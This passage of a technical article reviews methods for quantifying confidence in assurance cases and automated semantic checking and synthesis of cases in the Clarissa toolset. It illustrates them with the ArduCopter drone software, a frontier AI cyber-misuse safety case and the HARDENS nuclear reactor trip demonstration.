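Two of the new formulas need care. One example divides the risk into hazard 1 alone (60%), hazard 2 alone (30%) and everything else (10%), with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the corresponding subclaims. The weighted average, 90.5%, is a reasonable figure for the chance that the system copes with whichever situation arises. But the chance that all three subclaims are true cannot be higher than 80% if that is the chance that the third is true.

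The other example combines testing, which gives 95% confidence, with static analysis, which gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent, reducing it to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and doubts about independence are no reason to trust the tests less.

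### What the numbers are for

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate these figures only for arguments that people have already judged sound. Probabilities are a poor way to find a missing step or irrelevant evidence, and a good overall score can hide both. They suspect many earlier methods failed because they were meant to test the logic and measure confidence at the same time.

For sound cases, confidence values help teams decide how to allocate effort. For example, a team that accepts cheaper test coverage for less critical software might want to know how much confidence it is giving up. Clarissa can colour claims by confidence to show where more evidence would help, and users can override the calculated values. Rushby (2022) told the ARCOS teams in *Confidence Measures for Assurance Cases in CLARISSA* that probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions".

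People can also use the numbers to assess residual doubts. The risk of accepting a doubt depends on how likely that decision is to be wrong and on the worst that could then happen. By estimating each minor doubt, people can see how much the doubts add up to. If each unresolved warning from a static analyser has a 0.1% chance of hiding a real fault, ten warnings contribute at most 1% doubt and a hundred contribute at most 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby call a group of minor risks "manageable" if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold for concern. The only risks allowed in a finished case are manageable and negligible ones. Developers can leave these out of the calculation or include a justified estimate of the chance that they will do no harm.

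Confidence also matters when predicting reliability. Testing alone cannot show that aircraft software will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, because the tests would take about 115,000 years. With no other information, software that has run for a given time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. But if evaluators are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, they can expect about ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. Rushby bases this prediction on an overall judgement of the case, not on the sum of doubts.

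Being 95% confident that a system is safe is different from showing that it works 95% of the time. If a buyer needs a particular failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating it in the top claim and arguing for it directly.

### The dispute over putting a number on confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that track disbelief or uncertainty as well as belief, and one used weighted averages. Most of their inventors had offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods. (Bloomfield and Rushby have written that all 12 failed.)

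In one example, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the engineers' list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%. They worried that decision-makers would trust such figures because the calculation looked rigorous. They wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used the methods to approve a critical system.

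Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the probabilities are subjective and that numbers can mislead. They note that before the *Challenger* disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the O-rings. But words can also mislead. Planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

They also answer the counterexamples. In the hazard example, their method would give 89.9% with the strong hazard list and 0.009% with the weak one, and reviewers would already have rejected the second case as unsound. Where one very weak subclaim is averaged with 19 strong ones, they reply that nobody would have judged the weak one true, so the calculation would never have taken place. This depends on reviewers catching the weak subclaim, because if they miss it, it will still barely change an average.

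Another objection is that an author can raise an average by splitting up a strong subclaim. If one subclaim is at 95% and another at 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller ones at 95% raises it to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence. Their weighted formula offers a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten subclaims share the weight of the original.

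These replies address most of the odd results but not the demand for validation. The 2025 method comes with worked examples but no experiment showing that its figures are accurate or improve decisions. Of the 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Even so, researchers continue to propose new methods. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes one that assigns belief, disbelief and uncertainty to each part of an argument.

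### A trial on frontier AI

For *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried Clarissa's two original calculations on an argument about cyber misuse. They started from a published template arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause unacceptable cyber harm, and expanded parts of it with hypothetical details. One part claimed that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It had three subclaims:

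- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five more days.
- Staff take the system offline within a day of the top safety claim becoming false.

One side-claim was that these activities follow one another without delay. The team also recorded a defeater, which was that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure.

To estimate probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see the group's responses and revise their own. They used large language models in place of all the human experts. They argue that other people can reproduce this procedure and that it could be more transparent than asking a human panel. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

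The team needed 99.3% confidence in each component of a seven-component fragment to reach 95% overall. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence about uncertain future events, and expected a complete case to be harder still. A case with a hundred components would need 99.95% confidence in each, calculated by the sum of doubts. They concluded that confidence is difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case. They suggested that several independent arguments for the same claim might produce better figures.

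That would not help with the seven-day claim, which needs all three activities to succeed. The team's estimates for detection, revision and removal were 48%, 81% and 56%. Summing the doubts gives zero confidence, and multiplying the estimates gives about 22%. When Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example with their new method, they again got 22%, because each activity depends on the one before, so multiplication is the correct formula. By their own rule, however, nobody should have calculated a figure, because reviewers could not judge a subclaim with 48% confidence to be true.

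## Automated checks on meaning and automated construction of cases

An argument can pass every structural check while its sentences contradict each other. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes three faults that the diagram would not show in the earlier example of Tim, the student driver. A testimonial praising Tim's driving might mention a minor accident that never reached the official record, although a subclaim says he has had no accidents. The game might take place in a different state from the one that issued his licence. The case also includes nothing about the condition of his car.

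Murugesan and colleagues of the Clarissa team wanted software to catch such faults. Software can analyse claims written in a fully formal notation, but people find such notations hard to write and review. The team therefore formalises only a few key terms in each statement and keeps the English text beside them.

### From a sentence to a query

The team's main example is ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones. Their assurance case argues that it is fit to fly surveillance missions by itself inside a geofence, a boundary set before the flight. The analysis has four steps:

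1. **Fill in three fields.** For each node in ASCE, the author records an object, a property and an environment. "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" becomes the object `arducopter_software`, the property `fit_for_purpose` and the environment `arducopterEnv`.
2. **Export the case.** ASCE turns claims into predicates (statements that can be true of an object), argument steps into rules and evidence into facts. It saves the top claim as one query and its negation as another.
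3. **Write the rules.** People specify what a good case must satisfy, such as which properties an object cannot have at the same time.
4. **Run a query.** The logic engine s(CASP) starts from the query and works down through the rules that could establish it. If the query succeeds, the user gets a tree of reasons in a web browser. If it fails, the user can run the negated query to find out why.

A node with several objects and properties needs one more setting, because the English may not show which properties apply to which objects. "Consistent" and "verifiable" might each apply to both high-level and low-level requirements. But an author might mean that the high-level specification is traceable to the design and the low-level one to the test cases. ASCE offers three ways to pair objects with properties, and the export preserves the choice.

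### One ArduCopter claim in translation

The ArduCopter case has three main branches, one for each "overarching property". *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people want, *correctness* means that the software does what the specification requires, and *innocuity* means that the software has no unacceptable effects. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly recognises this approach as an alternative way to show compliance.

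Claim C29 says that the software is fit for purpose. Without identifiers for the files and descriptions, the exported rule amounts to this:

```
C29 (arducopter_software, fit_for_purpose, arducopterEnv) :-
    C30 (arducopter_software, posses_overarching_properties, arducopterEnv),
    S30 (overarching_properties, explored_as_means_of_compliance, arducopterEnv),
    (arducopter_software, fit_for_purpose, arducopterEnv).
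```

The symbol `:-` means "is true if", and the commas mean "and". C30 is the subclaim and S30 the side-claim. The last line repeats the content of C29. By default, ASCE also exports that content as a fact, so this condition is always met. Whether s(CASP) can establish C29 therefore depends on C30 and S30.

The translation also shows how little information the engine has. The formal version of S30 records only that somebody has *explored* the overarching properties as a means of compliance. A human reviewer might well question whether that is enough to show that software with these properties is fit for purpose. In s(CASP), the step holds because the author drew it. The engine also matches names by spelling. The misspelt `posses_overarching_properties` does no harm if every node uses it, but a corrected version elsewhere would count as a different property. Authors reduce this risk by defining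 the case's objects, properties and environments in advance.

### Proved false and not proved

s(CASP) has two kinds of negation. Classical negation, written `-p`, means that the program can prove p false. Default negation, written `not p`, means only that it cannot prove p true. Suppose p is "the program leaks memory". An analysis that rules out leaks establishes `-p`. If nobody has looked for leaks, `not p` holds but `-p` does not.

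The difference matters for defeaters. The logic program in Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, a workshop paper from September 2024, gives the rule for a claim with a defeater as

parent-claim :- subclaims, side-claims, -defeater

The claim holds only if the program can prove the defeater false. An uninvestigated defeater therefore blocks the claim, as the propagation rules require. With `not defeater` instead, an uninvestigated defeater would have no effect, because the program could not prove it true. An exact defeater needs two rules, one to make its target true and one to make it false.

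Default negation succeeds when something is missing, so it is useful for finding gaps. The team hoped to use it to discover defeaters automatically. Project slides from 2023, *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)*, list this among the automated analyses, but a year later Murugesan and colleagues said they were still exploring part of the technique.

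### The checks and the ArduCopter results

The most basic check runs the top claim as a query to find out whether the argument establishes it with no defeater left unresolved. Five others concern the content of the case:

| Check | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Properties that conflict | "Has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | All the properties that a claim needs | The top claim needs intent, correctness and innocuity |
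| Completeness | The same property for every object of a type | Every assessment has the property `process_complete` |
| Correct use of a theory | A match between the theory and its use in the case | The author has supplied the evidence that the theory demands |
| Compatibility of theories | Theories that should not appear together | Requirements testing for one level of criticality and code coverage for another |

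The check on theories is rather like checking a function call. A theory (a reusable template for part of a case) has variables where the case has particular objects. The ArduCopter case uses four theories, including one on static analysis. The top claim of that theory is that tool T shows, by static analysis, that code C has property P in environment E. In the ArduCopter case, the Checker Framework replaces T and ArduCopter replaces C. s(CASP) then checks that the properties match and that each replacement is of the right type.

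The compatibility check was added last. In October 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues were still working out how to write its rules. An example from 2024 uses the levels that DO-178C assigns to software according to how serious its failure would be. If a case includes requirements testing to level C but code coverage to level A, its developers may have mixed two standards of rigour by mistake.

The clearest result on ArduCopter came from the completeness check. The team's rule looked for any assessment X that met this condition:

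assessment(X) and not process_complete(X)

s(CASP) returned the security assessment, because the case did not record its process as complete. Murugesan and colleagues present this as a result on the actual case. It is a finding about the record, since default negation cannot distinguish an unfinished assessment from a finished one that nobody has marked as complete. They do not say which it was or whether anyone corrected it.

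The other outputs are weaker evidence. The team included the adequacy example, in which the software lacks the property `is_innocuous`, "for explanatory purposes". The failed query on the top claim mainly shows how the tool displays unresolved defeaters. Murugesan and colleagues present output from the consistency checks on the ArduCopter case but do not discuss the violations or say whether they were planted. They report no actual conflict between theories and no incorrectly applied theory. The published results show that the checks run on a realistic case, but include only one fault that the checks appear to have discovered.

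### Who writes the rules

s(CASP) has no knowledge of its own about drones, so it finds only conflicts and omissions that someone has anticipated. Even "safe" and "hazardous" are just two names until a rule says that nothing can be both. Adequacy rules need more expertise, because their author has to know what would be enough to support a claim.

In Tim's case, someone would have to record the accident that the testimonial mentions as a property of Tim, and write a rule that it conflicts with "no accidents". A person who did both would probably have noticed the contradiction already. The completeness check also wouldn't reveal that the case ignores Tim's car unless the author had listed the car among the relevant objects.

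The checks are more useful when a case is large or changes often. Two people may write conflicting claims hundreds of nodes apart, and a general rule catches the conflict wherever it occurs. Murugesan and colleagues point out that users can also run the same rules on every later version of a case. But the adequacy check, as they describe it, checks only that the required properties are present. It seems an author could satisfy it by stating a property without good evidence, and then only the query on the top claim, or a reviewer, would expose the problem.

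### Language models that fill in the fields

Filling in three fields for every node is tedious, so the team added open-source language models to ASCE to extract the object, property and environment from the English text. Bloomfield reported in May 2024 that the models were about 96% accurate on a collection of anonymised claims based on real cases. Some failures involved claims too general to interpret without more context, and in others the model elaborated on what the claim said.

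Bloomfield's slides do not give the number of claims, the model used or the standard for a correct translation. At the same rate, about eight claims in a 200-claim case would be mistranslated. One wrong property could hide a real contradiction or create a false one, and neither would be obvious from the English, which stays the same. The team also tested translation back into English, which could help authors because they would only have to compare two sentences.

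Neither of the team's later 2024 papers gives an accuracy figure, and Murugesan and colleagues call the language-model support "limited". Language models have improved greatly since then, so the same test would probably give a better result today, but an author would still need a way to find the remaining errors.

### Building a case from theories

Once theories and claims have a formal structure, software can also assemble arguments from them. ASCE does this one claim at a time. The author selects a theory for a claim and specifies the objects, and the tool creates that part of the argument and includes the theory's standard defeaters, which the author must then address.

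A separate research tool, the Synthesis Assistant, builds whole cases. It needs five inputs:

- a formalised top claim
- a description of the system and of artefacts such as its code, requirements and tests
- the theories to use
- possible defeaters
- the available evidence

It uses these to generate candidate arguments, each with a diagram and a written summary. Bloomfield suggests generating every case that satisfies some constraint, then choosing the cheapest or the easiest to understand. The tool can also identify evidence and components that no part of the argument uses.

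The team expects synthesis to reduce errors, speed up production and remove needless differences between cases. Reviewers would then spend more of their time checking whether the theories are right and suit the system, and whether they can trust the tools. This is sensible if many cases share the same theories. But sharing a theory also makes a mistake in it more serious, because the mistake would reappear in every case built from it. A library of standard defeaters cannot include doubts specific to a new system, so someone still has to look for them.

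Synthesis can also keep a case up to date as the software changes. Varadarajan and colleagues connected Clarissa to the Evidential Tool Bus, a system from the DesCert project that reruns analyses when their inputs change. They then staged an incident in which a programmer adds a dependency on log4j, a software library with a known security vulnerability:

1. The Tool Bus detects the new code and reruns the Checker Framework and the security analysis.
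2. The analysis finds that a required property, the absence of a resource leak, no longer holds.
3. Other tools store the new evidence.
4. The Synthesis Assistant builds a defeater with its own supporting argument and attaches it to the affected claim.

The demonstration connects a change in the code to a visible doubt in the assurance case. It covers a known vulnerability that an existing tool could detect, and the team had already specified which tools to run.

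### The HARDENS trial

The team's nuclear trial used a demonstration version of a reactor trip system, the equipment that shuts down a reactor when conditions become unsafe. The software company Galois had built it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a project called HARDENS (High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety). Galois' *Demonstrating Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Power Plant Systems* explains that engineers started with requirements in plain English and refined them step by step into hardware and software properties that they verified mathematically. They wrote some of the components by hand and generated others automatically.

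Bloomfield set out to reconstruct the reasoning behind this design as an Assurance 2.0 case, with help from Galois and NRC staff. Ten generic theories were enough to explain the core of that reasoning, with some additions for details such as the difference between handwritten and generated code. Eight of the ten divide a claim about requirements into narrower ones. For example, a system meets its requirements if the developers have captured them correctly and implemented them, and "captured correctly" means they are traceable, consistent and complete. The other two concern refinement from one description of the system to the next. The small number of theories is encouraging for readers of the case, although most of them contain much less specialist knowledge than the one on MC/DC testing.

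Galois had supplied instructions for generating much of the evidence, rather than the evidence in its usual form, and Bloomfield assumed that the instructions would work. He also recorded defeaters, including doubts about the specification of handwritten code, how the design met the independence requirements, and whether some refinement steps had been formally proved or merely transliterated from one notation to another. He noted that some of these doubts might come from his team's own misunderstanding and others from the limited scope of the demonstration.

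The trial left out the export to a logic program, confirmation measures, the propagation of confidence and the theories that link freedom from defects to risk. It therefore tested the method's structure and the synthesis of a case, but not the checks on meaning. Bloomfield also did not try to judge whether HARDENS would be acceptable in a real reactor.

This makes it hard to interpret Murugesan and colleagues' statement that evaluations on avionics and nuclear case studies drew positive feedback from authors and evaluators of assurance cases. If the nuclear study was HARDENS as Bloomfield described it in May 2024, the feedback cannot have concerned the automated checks. Murugesan and colleagues refer readers to the project's final report for details.

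### The nuclear follow-on

The NRC then sponsored research into a framework for safety assurance cases to make its reviews of digital safety systems more efficient and consistent. The research was to build on Clarissa and use HARDENS as the running example. Adelard's *Safety Assurance Case Workshop* (2024) invited the nuclear industry to a meeting that March to discuss its needs and the obstacles to adoption.

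This work probably produced a report dated 5 September 2025 on criteria for evaluating a safety assurance case for digital systems that protect operating reactors. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research* page includes the report in its list of publications but does not connect it with Adelard or Clarissa. The page, updated in May 2026, still lists assurance cases among its ongoing research topics.

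Some of the obstacles have little to do with software for writing cases. Sushil Birla, one of the NRC staff who helped with the HARDENS trial, and a colleague give their personal views on them in the slides *From abstract performance-based regulatory requirements to verifiable engineering requirements* (Birla and Carte, 2025). They propose that accredited third parties certify reusable building blocks, much as Bloomfield and Rushby want experts to pre-certify theories. But they list the lack of any infrastructure for such certification among the remaining challenges, along with ambiguous requirements, a shortage of training and poor economies of scale. They also think decision-makers do not understand what "reasonable assurance" would be for software or what it takes to get it.

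### Other tools and the missing measurements

Clarissa's competitors AdvoCATE and AACE also build cases from templates. AdvoCATE is a toolset that Denney, Pai and Pohl described in 2012, and AACE is a more recent environment for aerospace certification. In their 2024 workshop paper, Varadarajan and colleagues rate Clarissa and AACE above AdvoCATE for automated synthesis and for precision about what claims mean. They rate Clarissa above both for its handling of defeaters and its logic engine.

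Clarissa's own developers make this comparison in one paragraph and report no test of the three tools on the same case. They also credit s(CASP) with "complex probabilistic reasoning for defeaters", but the paper's rules for defeaters use true, false and unsupported, with no probabilities.

The team's 2023 and 2024 papers present lower costs and faster reviews as aims but give no measurements of time saved by evaluators. The 2024 workshop paper cites a then-forthcoming final report to DARPA, dated June 2024, as the source for the Synthesis Assistant's design. For a programme meant to speed up certification, the most useful figure would be how long evaluators take to reach a sound verdict with and without Clarissa.
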